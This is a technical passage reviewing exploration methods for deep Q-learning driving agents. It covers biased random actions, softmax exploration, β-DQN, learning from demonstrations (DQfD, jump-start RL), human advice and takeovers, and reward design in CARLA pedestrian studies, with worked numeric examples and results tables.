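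Here μ_min is the share of time the agent spends on its rarest state-action pair, and t_mix is roughly the time until the starting point stops mattering. The first term dominates when high accuracy is required, and a matching lower bound shows that this algorithm cannot avoid the dependence on 1/μ_min.

On a speed ladder with a top level of 10, uniform draws give 1/μ_min of about 8.4 million, because the car almost never gets to the top. An 80 percent bias raises this to about 305 million, because the car spends four fifths of its time at top speed and almost never slows to a standstill. A permanent strong bias would therefore leave low speeds rarely visited. The break-even bias of 4/9 spreads the car's time evenly over all eleven levels, which lowers 1/μ_min to 99.

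This problem is less severe when episodes start from rest. Under the 80 percent rule, the car then spends about 1.6 steps of each episode at standstill and tries full braking there once in 16 episodes, but this matters little because braking a stationary car does nothing. Braking at speed behind another car matters far more, and there each level of braking gets only one random draw in 25. If the car must brake three times in a row to avoid a collision, uniform draws produce that sequence with probability (4/6)³, or 30 percent, and biased draws with probability 0.16³, or 0.4 percent. Q-learning can learn the manoeuvre from separate fragments, because each target covers a single step, but the replay memory will rarely contain the states midway through, when the car has slowed but is still close to the one ahead.

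Even fewer results cover agents whose behaviour changes as they learn. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) covers a behaviour policy that mixes a softmax over the current Q-values with a uniform share, which keeps the probability of every action at or above ε divided by the number of actions. It leaves the finite-data analysis of epsilon-greedy open. For the car, uniform draws guarantee each action a probability of at least 0.167ε, while the 80 percent rule guarantees only 0.04ε. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) notes that if a behaviour policy excludes an action, μ_min is zero and the general bound gives no guarantee. It adds that an expert's data can still be more informative than a general sample because an expert leaves out mainly bad actions, but this reasoning does not justify excluding braking from the first episodes.

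Unlike a table, a neural network fits the average transition in its batches, so if four in five transitions are accelerations, most of the error that training reduces concerns acceleration. Its estimates for braking then rest on few examples, and the maximum in the target will select them whenever they are too high. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *β-DQN*, describe this as a missing-data problem: when the memory lacks some transitions, the ordinary update may fail to converge even for the actions the memory contains. They train a second network to estimate β(a|s), the probability of each action in each state under past behaviour, and restrict the maximum to actions with β above a threshold. With a table, this restricted update provably converges to the best values that the stored experience supports.

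Their experiments used a threshold of 0.05. Under the 80 percent rule with ε = 1, each of the four levels of braking has a probability of 0.04, so an accurate β would remove them all from the target and leave acceleration as the only next action considered. A designer who combines the two methods has to lower the threshold or weaken the bias.

### Letting the Q-values set the bias

A person who fixes η in advance uses knowledge of the task, such as the fact that a parked car has to accelerate. That bias works from the first step and does not depend on how good the network is. It also stays the same when the car is about to hit something, unless the designer makes it depend on the state. The alternative is to compute η from the Q-values, so that the random draw favours actions that look promising in the current state. The usual formula is the *softmax* or Boltzmann distribution,

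$$\eta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\kappa}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)/\kappa}}$$

where κ is the *temperature*. At a very high temperature all actions become equally likely, and near zero the agent almost always takes the greedy action. Some agents draw every action from the softmax. Others keep the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and use the softmax only for the rest, a combination that *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces to Wiering's *Max-Boltzmann* rule of 1999.

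Chen and colleagues weighted their double DQN agent's random actions by Q-value, arguing that a uniform draw carries no information about which actions are worth trying. They do not give a formula for the weighting. In 50 tests, the agent entered the roundabout 80 percent of the time, reached the first exit 52 percent of the time, the second 38 percent and the desired exit 8 percent, but it never reached the goal. Soft actor-critic, a method for continuous control that learns a deliberately random policy, reached the goal in 58 percent of tests. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to insufficient exploration by double DQN. They also report that nearly all failures were rear-end collisions, which they attribute to an input image that showed other cars' speeds only indirectly. They did not train a double DQN agent with uniform draws, so their results cannot show whether the weighting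 helped.

Huang and colleagues did make that comparison, on games and simple control tasks. Their network has two branches on top of shared layers, an ordinary DQN and one that outputs η directly. Training raises η for actions with above-average value and adds an entropy bonus, weighted by α, which keeps the distribution broad. The optimal η is proportional to e^{Q(s,a)/α}, which is again a softmax. They prefer learning the distribution to computing it because early Q-values contain false positives, and a softmax over those values can concentrate on a poor action too soon. The entropy bonus is meant to keep the draws nearly random until the values become reliable, and the algorithm adjusts α automatically to maintain a minimum entropy.

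They tested this preference-guided DQN in nine environments, with five random seeds each, against DQN, double DQN, a duelling version of double DQN and NoisyNet, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights. The preference-guided DQN scored 83 percent higher than DQN on *Amidar*, 62 percent higher on *Crazy Climber* and about 45 percent higher on *Alien* and *Berzerk*. On *Berzerk* it reached DQN's best score with 85 percent fewer frames. It did worse than DQN only on *Fishing Derby*, where it scored 32.1 against 33.0 for DQN and 38.0 for the duelling version, and learned about 10 percent more slowly than DQN. The improvement was small on the mountain car task, the closest of the nine to a stalled vehicle. All methods solved it, and the preference-guided DQN needed 12 percent fewer episodes than DQN.

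Better exploration explains only part of these gains. When Huang and colleagues kept the two-branch network but chose random actions uniformly, it still clearly outperformed DQN on *Alien* and *Amidar*, the two games they used for this check. Learning the preferences evidently improved the shared layers. The full method did better still, so choosing random actions non-uniformly also helped.

### A comparison on a simulated street

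*Dealing with uncertainty* (Zangirolami and Borrotti, 2023) compared seven exploration strategies for a car driving in a small residential neighbourhood in the AirSim simulator. The agent was a double DQN with a recurrent layer, which let it use earlier camera images. It chose among five steering angles at a constant speed, and the reward was highest at the centre of the road. Each agent trained for a million steps and then drove 300 test episodes from ten new starting points. The table gives the share of test episodes without a collision for two replay memory sizes.

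| Strategy | ε | Random draw | Memory of 1,000 episodes | Memory of 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing epsilon-greedy | From 1 to 0.01 | Uniform | 49.0% | 44.5% |
| Constant epsilon-greedy | 0.05 | Uniform | 59.8% | 35.7% |
| VDBE | Follows changes in Q-values | Uniform | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| BMC | Follows a Bayesian estimate | Uniform | 86.7% | 72.5% |
| Max-Boltzmann | 0.05 | Softmax | 84.1% | 69.3% |
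| VDBE-Softmax | Follows changes in Q-values | Softmax | 87.5% | 75.9% |
| Softmax | None, every action is a draw | Softmax | 82.3% | 75.9% |

Constant epsilon-greedy and Max-Boltzmann used the same ε, so comparing them isolates the effect of η. The softmax draw raised the collision-free rate by 24 percentage points with the smaller memory and by 34 with the larger one. However, the Bayesian method kept the uniform draw and did about as well by changing only ε, which it soon brought close to zero. The softmax was also nearly greedy, because its temperature was only 0.1, so both successful methods removed most of the car's random swerves. Zangirolami and Borrotti suspect that uniform draws impaired learning. The softmax may therefore have helped without finding better actions to try.

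Each percentage comes from a single trained agent, so the 300 test episodes do not show how much the result would vary if training were repeated. Changing only the memory size changed the figure for constant epsilon-greedy by 24 points, as much as the softmax draw gained with the smaller memory. The car could not stop, so the experiment provides no evidence about stalling.

### When the Q-values already favour standing still

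For a car at rest, braking and coasting all amount to the same thing. Suppose these five actions have equal Q-values and accelerating differs from them by d. The softmax then gives acceleration the probability

$$\eta(\text{accelerate})=\frac{e^{d/\kappa}}{5+e^{d/\kappa}}$$

If the Q-value of accelerating is higher than the others by three times the temperature, the probability of drawing it is 80 percent, the same as under the fixed rule above. If it is lower by the same amount, the probability is 1 percent, far below the 16.7 percent of a uniform draw. In learned stalling, the agent has learned higher Q-values for standing still, so weighting the draw by Q-values makes the stall worse. Weighting can help with random stalling, but only after the agent has found a reward for moving. Even then, the Q-value of accelerating must lead by about 1.4 times the temperature before its probability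 passes the 44 percent at which the car tends to gain speed, because five other actions share the rest of the draw. A reward for speed, such as the one Chen and colleagues used, could produce such a lead.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, prove a similar result for a much simpler problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two options and there are no states. One option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 with a probability slightly above one half and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. If the first try of the better option pays nothing and the temperature falls too fast from the start, there is a fixed chance that the agent never tries that option again. Standing still resembles the safe option, and driving resembles the uncertain one, with an early crash as the first try that pays nothing. The softmax fails here because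 it gives an estimate based on one trial the same weight as an estimate based on a thousand. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues fix this by adding more randomness to the estimates of options that the agent has rarely tried.

Two DQN agents that control power grids have a related weakness. According to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they simulated the actions with the highest Q-values and chose the one with the best immediate reward. This made training more stable and much more efficient, but it can overlook actions that bring rewards only later, as setting off from standstill often does.

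*PrefPoE* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a method outside deep Q-learning, has the same dependence on early value estimates. It gives a PPO agent a second output that learns to favour actions with above-average estimated value. The agent raises this preference to a power λ, multiplies it by its ordinary policy and draws actions from the product. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average return over five seeds rose from 1,276 to 5,375. The method also improved on plain PPO by 30 to 276 percent in three tasks with discrete actions. Most of the HalfCheetah gain came from multiplying the two distributions, which raised the return to 4,296 even without guidance from the value estimates.

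Multiplying the two distributions amplifies any bias they share. If acceleration has a probability of 10 percent in both and each of the other five actions has 18 percent, then with λ = 0.5 the combined probability of acceleration is 7.6 percent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the value estimates, which are clearly poor in an agent that has wrongly learned to stand still.

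A fixed bias towards acceleration does not depend on the Q-values, so it keeps the car moving even when they favour standing still, as long as ε is high enough. For the Q-values to recover, the agent must also gather enough examples of braking in time.

### Favouring actions the agent has rarely tried

Some recent DQN methods favor exploratory actions that the agent knows little about. Zhang and colleagues also use their estimate β for this purpose. One of their exploration policies picks at random among actions with a β below 5 or 10 percent. In states with no such actions, it takes the best well-tested one. Other policies try actions whose Q-values are high but poorly supported. A controller selects one policy per episode based on recent returns and the amount of exploration.

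In a small demonstration of β-DQN, standard DQN failed in a way similar to learned stalling. The task was a grid with a cliff, where the agent received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling and 0 for any other move. Standard DQN learned to avoid the cliff but never reached the goal, while β-DQN explored the whole grid and reached it. If a car had learned to stand still, acceleration from rest would become rare in its replay memory, and β-DQN's rule would start to choose it without a designer having to mark it as essential. The rule would also favour rarely tried actions that lead to crashes.

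Over six larger grid tasks, with ten seeds each, β-DQN succeeded in 83 percent of episodes on average and DQN in 49 percent. On the harder of two tasks with deadly lava, β-DQN succeeded in only 16 percent. Repeating random actions for several steps, as Dabney and colleagues proposed, did worse than plain DQN in this comparison, at 21 percent, because the agent kept running into obstacles. An agent that used only the 5 percent coverage policy, which seeks neglected actions, also learned little in most of the environments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new states often bring no better rewards.

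An agent benefits most from knowing what it has already tried when success takes a long, exact sequence of actions. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) compares uniform random choice with a DQN that is rewarded for exploring. In a task with two actions and one informative sequence of seven, uniform choice needs 2⁷ = 128 episodes on average to play that sequence once. Uniform choice struggled to cover the sequence, but the exploring DQN succeeded. In an easier task, uniform choice was slightly better.

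A DQN can also explore by sampling one set of Q-values that its experience still allows and following it consistently. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) proposes such an agent, DP-DQN, which represents its uncertainty with a single network, where an earlier method needed several. If some of the samples rank acceleration first at every low speed, the car will keep accelerating while the agent follows one of them, without the random braking that holds back an epsilon-greedy agent. Once the agent's experience has ruled out all such samples, the car will stand still, as it would with any other agent that has learned to stall.

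## Demonstrations and advice as a guide to exploration

In *demonstration-guided exploration*, a demonstrator that already performs the task reasonably well influences which actions the agent tries or which experience it trains on. The demonstrator can be a human driver, an older policy, a hand-written rule or a planning program. Its choices depend on the state, so it accelerates when the road is clear and brakes when another car is close ahead, whereas an agent exploring with a fixed bias accelerates equally often in both situations.

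The table compares the fixed 80 percent bias with a demonstrator that chooses 80 percent of the actions, with the rest drawn uniformly at random. The agent's Q-values do not yet affect which actions are taken.

| Source of the actions | Accelerates on a clear road | Accelerates close behind a car | Brakes, at any strength, close behind a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
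| Fixed bias towards acceleration | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Demonstrator 80%, uniform draw 20% | 83.3% | 3.3% | 93.3% |

If the car must brake three times in a row to avoid a collision, the guided agent makes all three choices correctly with probability 0.933³, or 81 percent, compared with 0.4 percent under the fixed bias. It also gets the car moving from rest at least as quickly. However, the agent sees few of the mistakes it will later have to avoid.

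### Demonstrations in the replay memory

Putting recordings of a human driver in the replay memory is not enough to train a deep Q-network, even though Q-learning is off-policy and can learn from another agent's actions. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) explain in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that a demonstrator takes only some of the possible actions in each state, so no data tie the network's estimates for the other actions to realistic values.

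In the crash example from the first section, the untrained estimates in state B, close behind another car, were 4 for accelerating, 3 for full braking and at most 2 for the other actions. If the recorded driver always brakes fully in B, the memory contains no transition in which a car accelerates there, so no target corrects the estimate of 4. If the driver coasted into B from state A for a reward of −1, the target for coasting in A is −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, whereas using the estimate for braking, which the driver actually did in B, would give only 1.7. Further updates spread this overestimate to the states before A. When the agent starts to drive, it accelerates in B and crashes.

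Hester and colleagues add a *margin loss*, which training reduces along with the ordinary Q-learning error:

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\,[\,Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\,] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action in state s. The margin l is 0 for that action and positive for every other action, for which Hester and colleagues set it to 0.8. In B, with the margin added, accelerating counts as 4.8, full braking as 3 and every other action as 2.8 or less, so the loss is 4.8 − 3 = 1.8. Reducing the loss lowers the estimate for accelerating and raises the one for full braking, until full braking leads every other action by at least 0.8. If the Q-learning targets hold the estimate for full braking at 3, the estimate for accelerating must fall to 2.2. The target for coasting in A is then 1.7.

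Accelerating in B would bring a reward of −100. The margin loss ranks the actions correctly but doesn't capture how bad the worse one is. It also applies only in demonstrated states. A margin of 0.8 suited Atari scores on a logarithmic scale, but a designer whose rewards run to −100 would have to choose a new margin.

The formula takes a maximum, so it penalises only one action at a time. If 70 percent braking had an estimate of 2.5, it too would violate the margin, but the loss would not penalise it until the estimate for accelerating had fallen. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a strict version that penalises every action that violates the margin at once. The difference matters most when there are many actions, and the strict version did considerably better than the original in many simulated block-building tasks with rare rewards.

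The complete algorithm, DQfD, trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates before the agent takes its first step. Besides the margin loss, it uses the double DQN error, a ten-step version of that error and a penalty on large network weights. The ten-step version carries rewards back along the demonstration faster, and the weight penalty keeps the network from memorising the small set of demonstrations. The agent then acts epsilon-greedily with ε = 0.01 and trains on a mixture of its own transitions and the demonstrations, which stay in the memory permanently. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations.

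Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. A human played each game between three and twelve times, which produced 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher on 41 of the 42 games than an advanced DQN trained without demonstrations. The DQN needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the best human demonstration on 14 games, whereas an agent that only imitated the human did worse than the human on every game.

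These results depend partly on how the agent learns from the recordings. When Hester and colleagues removed the margin loss on two games, the agent started much worse and improved more slowly. Two older methods that only put demonstrations in the memory also did worse than DQfD on both games. Hester and colleagues name autonomous vehicles among the intended uses because a real system has to perform well from the start, but failures in their experiments only lost the agent points in a game.

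### A guide that acts first and hands over

A demonstrator can also control the first part of each episode. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a fixed *guide policy* for the first h steps and the learning agent for the rest. In a 300-step drive, the guide might drive for the first 250 steps and the agent for the last 50. When the two together reach a chosen level of performance, h falls to 200, and it keeps falling in the same way until the agent drives alone. The agent can be a DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration.

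The guide spares the agent the long sequence of lucky actions that it would otherwise need to reach a useful state. Where epsilon-greedy exploration from scratch needs exponentially many steps, as in the earlier chain, Uchendu and colleagues prove that the number grows only polynomially with the length of the episode if a guide reaches the right states. They measure this with a number C, chosen so that at no time step does the best policy visit any state more than C times as often as the guide does. For a table of values, the remaining shortfall in performance is at most of the order

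$$\frac{C\,H^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}A}{T^{1/2}}$$

for episodes of H steps, S states, A actions and an amount of training T. Doubling C therefore quadruples the training that this bound requires. The guide only has to reach good states and may choose poor actions once it is there.

Uchendu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up either any object or a particular one. They built the guide by *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions. The table gives success rates for two sizes of demonstration set. QT-Opt is a form of Q-learning for continuous actions, and here its memory included the demonstrations. AW-Opt was designed to combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

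| Method | Any object, 20 demonstrations | Any object, 20,000 | Particular object, 20 | Particular object, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning alone | 19% | 92% | 5% | 48% |
| AW-Opt | 33% | 93% | 44% | 55% |
| QT-Opt | 0% | 93% | 29% | 27% |
| QT-Opt with a guide, h shrinking | 91% | 95% | 54% | 55% |
| QT-Opt with a guide, h random | 89% | 94% | 53% | 56% |

A policy trained to copy 20 demonstrations picked up an object in only one attempt in five, but using it as a guide for QT-Opt led to 91 percent success. With 20,000 demonstrations, the advantage almost disappeared on the easier task. Choosing h at random in every episode led to nearly the same final success as shrinking it step by step, though learning was slower at first. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the states in which the guide leaves the agent.

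The shrinking schedule suits a task that gives its reward at the end. In driving, the agent would learn last how to set off from rest. Early in training, it would take over a moving car in traffic, where a bad action is more likely to cause a collision than at standstill. If it still chose most actions uniformly at random, the car would soon stop. A designer would therefore have to check, before h reaches zero, that the agent can both set off and keep the car moving.

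The guide can cause a stall. Uchendu and colleagues warn that a guide trained to stay still in a maze could hold the agent back until the handover is complete, and make learning slower than with random exploration. An old driving policy that had learned to stand still would slow a car's learning in the same way.

### Old policies and stored rules

In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006), the agent follows an old policy with probability ψ at each step and otherwise acts epsilon-greedily on its new Q-values. In the experiments, ψ was 1 at the first step of each episode and shrank by 5 percent at every step after that. The epsilon-greedy choices became greedier as ψ fell. After about 14 steps, the agent followed the old policy half the time and split the rest evenly between random and greedy actions.

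Because ψ was reset to 1 at the start of every episode, the old policy always chose the first action, and it controlled about 20 steps per episode on average. At ten decisions per second, that would be about two seconds of driving, mostly at the start, when the car is stationary and needs the guidance.

Fernández and Veloso tested the reuse of old policies on a simulated robot that had to find a goal in a building with several rooms. When the old policy led to a different goal in the same room, the agent learned much faster than it did from scratch. When it used policies for two very different goals, it learned more slowly than it did from scratch. The rewards from only 25 episodes were enough to identify the most useful old policy, so Fernández and Veloso used them to choose which policy to reuse. An old motorway policy might likewise help a car learn to drive on another motorway but hinder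 it in a car park.

Bignold and colleagues, who used a simulated car with a minimum speed, applied the same idea to advice. Their agent stored each recommendation and at first followed it on 80 percent of later visits to the same state, then less often with each episode. The advisers were programs, some of which imitated how accurate and available people had been in an earlier trial.

The gradual decline in reliance on advice was essential in the mountain car task, where the adviser was right about 95 percent of the time. An agent that always followed its stored advice learned quickly at first, but as wrong recommendations accumulated, the car lost the momentum it needed and got stuck. The agent that relied gradually less on the advice kept outperforming Q-learning without advice.

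For the simulated car, the adviser supplied two rules: turn left if an obstacle is on the right, and turn right if one is on the left. The rules worked about as well as 232 recommendations for individual states, and both forms of advice did better than unaided Q-learning in reward and in steps per episode. Neither rule concerned acceleration, and the minimum speed already kept the car moving, so the experiment tested guidance for steering only. Bignold and colleagues did not count training collisions separately.

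### Advice that changes the choice of action

A person who watches the agent can also approve or disapprove of what it does. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, trained a model Ĥ(s, a) to predict this feedback and compared four ways of using it. *Action biasing* adds the prediction to the Q-values only when the agent chooses an action:

$$a = \arg\max_a\,[\,Q(s,a) + \beta\,\hat H(s,a)\,]$$

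Under *control sharing*, the agent takes the model's highest-rated action with probability β and otherwise chooses its own. Knox and Stone note that this is equivalent to Fernández and Veloso's rule. The other two methods also change what the agent learns. *Reward shaping* adds βĤ to the reward, and *Q augmentation* adds it to the Q-values during both action selection and training.

Suppose the trainer's model gives −2 for accelerating in state B, +1 for full braking and 0 for everything else. With β = 1, accelerating scores 4 − 2 = 2 and full braking scores 3 + 1 = 4, so the car brakes, as it does for any β above 1/3. Under control sharing with β = 0.8, the car brakes fully in 80% of cases, but in the other 20% the false estimate of 4 can still make it accelerate.

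In tests on mountain car and on balancing a pole on a cart, action biasing and control sharing did best. Reward shaping made no significant difference to pole balancing, even at its best setting. Knox and Stone concluded that advice works better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it interferes with value learning.

However, their agents learned with Sarsa, which is on-policy, while a DQN uses off-policy Q-learning. If action biasing makes the car brake in B, the one-step target for entering B from A is 1.7 under Sarsa but 2.6 under Q-learning, which still uses the false estimate of 4. Because the advice prevents the crash that would correct this estimate, the car accelerates in B once β falls below 1/3.

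Knox and Stone also let a trainer step in while the agent was learning. The influence of the advice rose in states where the trainer had recently given feedback and faded elsewhere. Both methods outperformed Sarsa alone, but the evidence is weak because each condition had only three runs and the trainer was one of the researchers.

#### Suggestions that change the training data

In *Parallelized Interactive Machine Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen and Hickey (2018) had a human trainer advise a car controlled by a DQN in AirSim, the driving simulator that Zangirolami and Borrotti later used. The car went forward, left or right at constant throttle. When the trainer suggested an action, the program added the latest frame to the replay memory again with that action and an increased reward. The suggestion changed the training data but did not directly steer the car, so it is closer to reward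 shaping than to action biasing.

With suggestions, the car learned to turn left at a junction where the ordinary DQN car drove into a fence. The trainer raised the reward based on their opinion of an action whose result the car had not experienced, so a bad suggestion could mislead the agent for as long as it stayed in the memory. Chen and Hickey's abstract also describes a DQN that starts from a network trained on human driving, but they say in their conclusion that they did not manage to include it, so their results cover only the suggestions.

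#### A planner as an extra action

Another option is to let the agent decide when to take advice. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Single-step Options for Adversary Driving*, gave a DQN agent four ordinary actions (accelerate, slow down, do nothing and change lane to the right) and a fifth that follows a conventional planning program. The network estimates a Q-value for following the planner as it does for the other actions. If the planner causes crashes in certain situations, its Q-value there falls and the agent learns to choose one of the other actions instead.

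The car had to cross from the leftmost of four lanes to the rightmost among 19 vehicles. Seven of these changed lanes at random without checking for others. The planner assumed the other vehicles stayed in lane, so it was often wrong. The table gives the results after 10,000 training episodes.

| Driver | Test episodes with a collision | Test episodes that reached the right lane |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 14.2% | 69.4% |
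| DQN with four actions | 6.0% | 70.1% |
| DQN with the planner as a fifth action | 2.1% | 85.0% |

Sakib and colleagues also tracked the share of episodes with a collision during training. It fell much faster with the planner than without it, and ended at about 4 percent, twice the rate in the test. They attribute the difference to the remaining exploration (ε = 0.02). At one decision every 16 milliseconds, the agent makes a random lane change about once every four seconds.

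A uniform draw selects the planner with probability 1/5, the same as any other action, so the planner doesn't dominate the early episodes the way a guide policy does. The agent therefore also collects evidence about what happens when it ignores the advice. But it still has to crash in training, and it would crash less often if the planner or another competent driver made most of the early decisions.

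### What good driving leaves out

Competent drivers rarely crash or come close to crashing, so recordings of their driving contain little evidence about the actions they avoid. Sakib and colleagues make this point about human drivers in general, who have far more practice in ordinary traffic than in accidents. Uchendu and colleagues add that value functions need both good and bad data to start well. In one of their experiments, a fairly good policy got worse when training continued with an untrained value function, because the value function's early estimates guided it poorly.

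Demonstrations leave out some actions in familiar states, such as accelerating in B. The margin loss partly addresses these by ranking them below the demonstrator's action, but it helps much less in states the demonstrator never entered. An agent that brakes slightly too late ends up closer to the car ahead than any recorded driver did, and its next action then depends on how the network extrapolates from safer distances. Another mistake can take it even farther from the recorded states.

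Continued exploration eventually fills both gaps, but it can take much longer to correct a Q-value that is too low than one that is too high. An agent that overestimates a dangerous action takes it and corrects the estimate after crashing, often several times. But it may hardly ever try a good action that it underestimates, only about one visit in 600 with ε = 0.01 and six actions. The margin loss makes underestimates more likely because it pushes down the value of every action the demonstrator did not choose, including any that are better. DQfD has beaten the best human scores, which shows that an agent can overcome this problem, at least in games that allow it hundreds of millions of steps.

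*Recovery data* show how a competent driver gets out of a bad situation. A designer can collect them by starting the demonstrator in awkward positions, or by having a person take over when the agent is about to make a mistake. In DAgger, an early algorithm, an expert gives the right action for states that the learner itself has reached. Hester and colleagues point out that DAgger needs an expert throughout training and, because it only imitates, can't learn to outperform that expert.

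An agent that can ask for help must decide when to ask. García and Fernández, in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine policy reuse with a teacher's advice and estimate the risk of failure from a state's distance to the states the agent already knows. This distance shows where the agent lacks data, but an unfamiliar state need not be dangerous. An empty road in a new place can be far from every state in memory, while a slightly smaller gap between vehicles may make a crash unavoidable even though the state closely resembles known ones. The method assumes that the effects of actions change smoothly between states, but they change abruptly when a collision occurs.

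Recent driving research relies heavily on takeovers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, had a person supervise a learning vehicle and override its action when necessary. The algorithm trains the value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the overridden action towards −1. It uses no other reward, and it spreads these labels to earlier states through discounted targets. The agent therefore learns from a mistake without having to crash. They trained driving policies this way in simulation and directly on a real vehicle. Their method uses a soft actor-critic with continuous controls, so it supports learning from takeovers in general more than any particular DQN design.

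Takeover labels, like the margin loss, do not distinguish a crash from a mildly unwise manoeuvre, since both receive −1. They can also miss an earlier mistake that led to the takeover. Suppose the person replaces acceleration in B with braking, and the agent learns to brake there. If the person did not also override the acceleration in A that led to B, the target for accelerating in A is roughly 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is a good value on this scale. From these labels alone, the agent learns to get out of B but not to avoid it. A reward for keeping a safe distance would supply the missing information.

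Human drivers also have habits that an agent should not copy. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a driver who stays behind a slow vehicle for safety when overtaking would be better. Their agent first learns from human takeovers, then trains a second policy to maximise an ordinary reward. During this second phase, it switches between the two policies according to its confidence in each, which it derives from the predicted spread of future rewards. The agent outperformed conventional reinforcement learning and imitation learning in simulated driving, and Li and colleagues also tested it on real roads. The switching depends on the accuracy of the confidence estimate, which comes from a network trained on the agent's own experience and is therefore least reliable in rare situations that neither the person nor the agent has encountered.

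## Two driving studies that favoured acceleration at the start

Two research groups have trained driving agents with a fixed bias towards acceleration instead of a demonstrator. Both used a double DQN in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and wanted the agent to experience collisions early in training. One agent drove among pedestrians, and the other drove behind a single car.

### A car among pedestrians

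Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2020), in *Behavioral decision-making for urban autonomous driving in the presence of pedestrians*, trained their agent on a city road with crossings but no traffic lights. The car followed a given route, so the agent controlled only its speed. Ten pedestrians started near the car. Each had a 60 percent chance of using a crosswalk, 20 percent of crossing illegally and 20 percent of staying on the pavement. When pedestrians fell too far behind, new ones appeared nearby.

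Every 0.1 seconds, the agent received the car's speed and a grid of one-metre cells showing where the pedestrians were, how they were moving and whether they were on a walkway, a crossing or the road. Its network had a memory of recent steps, which helped it judge where a pedestrian was going. The agent had four actions. "Accelerate" raised the target speed by 1 km/h, "slow down" lowered it by 1 km/h, "brake" applied the brakes fully, and "steer", despite its name, kept the current speed.

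Training lasted 200 episodes of at most 1,000 steps each, while ε fell linearly from 1.0 to 0.1. For the first few episodes, random action selection slightly favoured "accelerate" and "steer", so that the car would learn to move early and "subsequently encounter collision situations sooner". Deshpande and colleagues do not give the probabilities or say how many episodes were biased.

Even a slight bias can make a large difference with these actions. Suppose each speed level is 1 km/h and braking always returns the car to a standstill, which is roughly right at low speeds. With four equally likely actions, the car needs 352 steps on average to reach 5 km/h and 43,780 to reach 10 km/h. If "accelerate" and "steer" each have a probability of 30 percent and the other two 20 percent each, the averages fall to 123 and 4,091. Favouring "steer" helps because the car keeps its speed when steering,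 which leaves fewer steps on which it can slow down.

The average reward rose at first as the agent learned to move, dropped suddenly when the car began to hit pedestrians, and rose again as the agent learned to avoid them. The number of steps per episode also fell and recovered, because a collision ends the episode. An agent with uniform draws would probably show the same pattern if it also learned to move before it learned to brake. The bias should make the drop come earlier, but Deshpande and colleagues did not train an agent without it, so we can't tell from their curve how much earlier. They also did not report how many collisions happened in training.

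Any lasting benefit of the bias must have come through the network's weights. The replay memory held only the latest 50 episodes, so all transitions from the biased phase were gone well before training ended.

Deshpande and colleagues compared the trained agent with CARLA's rule-based driver, which drove at up to 15 km/h and braked for pedestrians crossing within seven metres. Each drove ten test episodes.

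| Driver | Episodes without a collision | Average speed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 40% | 7.79 km/h | 82.6 m |
| Trained agent | 70% | 6.09 km/h | 123.1 m |

The agent had three collisions and the rule-based driver six. If both drivers were equally safe, a gap at least this large would occur in about 37 percent of such tests. A test would need about 40 episodes per driver to detect a true difference between rates of 40 and 70 percent four times out of five. The agent also drove more slowly, which may account for part of its advantage. The rule-based driver does not learn, so the comparison provides no evidence about the exploration bias.

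### When standing still costs as much as a crash

The agent lost 1 point for each step at a standstill and 10 points for a collision, and the discount factor was 0.9. Standing still forever is therefore worth

$$-1 - 0.9 - 0.9^2 - \dots = -\frac{1}{1-0.9} = -10$$

which is exactly the value of an immediate crash. A crash that happens later costs less in discounted terms. Ten steps from now it is worth only −3.5, and until then the car earns a reward for its speed on every step with no pedestrian close by. With these two penalties alone, an agent with correct Q-values would rather drive and eventually crash than stand still forever.

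A third penalty makes crashing less attractive. When a pedestrian is less than three seconds from a collision with the car, a penalty of 3 minus the number of seconds left replaces the agent's reward for speed. The table shows the discounted value of four courses of action.

| What the car does | Value |
|---|---|
| Stands still forever | −10 |
| Hits a pedestrian on this step | −10 |
| Waits 3 seconds, then drives at the speed limit without further penalties | −9.2 |
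| Continues towards a pedestrian one second away and hits them | −18.9 |

With ten steps per second, a discount factor of 0.9 makes rewards more than a few seconds away almost worthless. Waiting three seconds for a pedestrian to cross is so heavily discounted that it is worth nearly as little as standing still forever, and only 0.8 points more than an immediate crash. The penalty for getting too close gives the agent most of its reason to brake. Without that penalty, the −1 and the −10 would produce an agent that moves readily but has little reason to wait.

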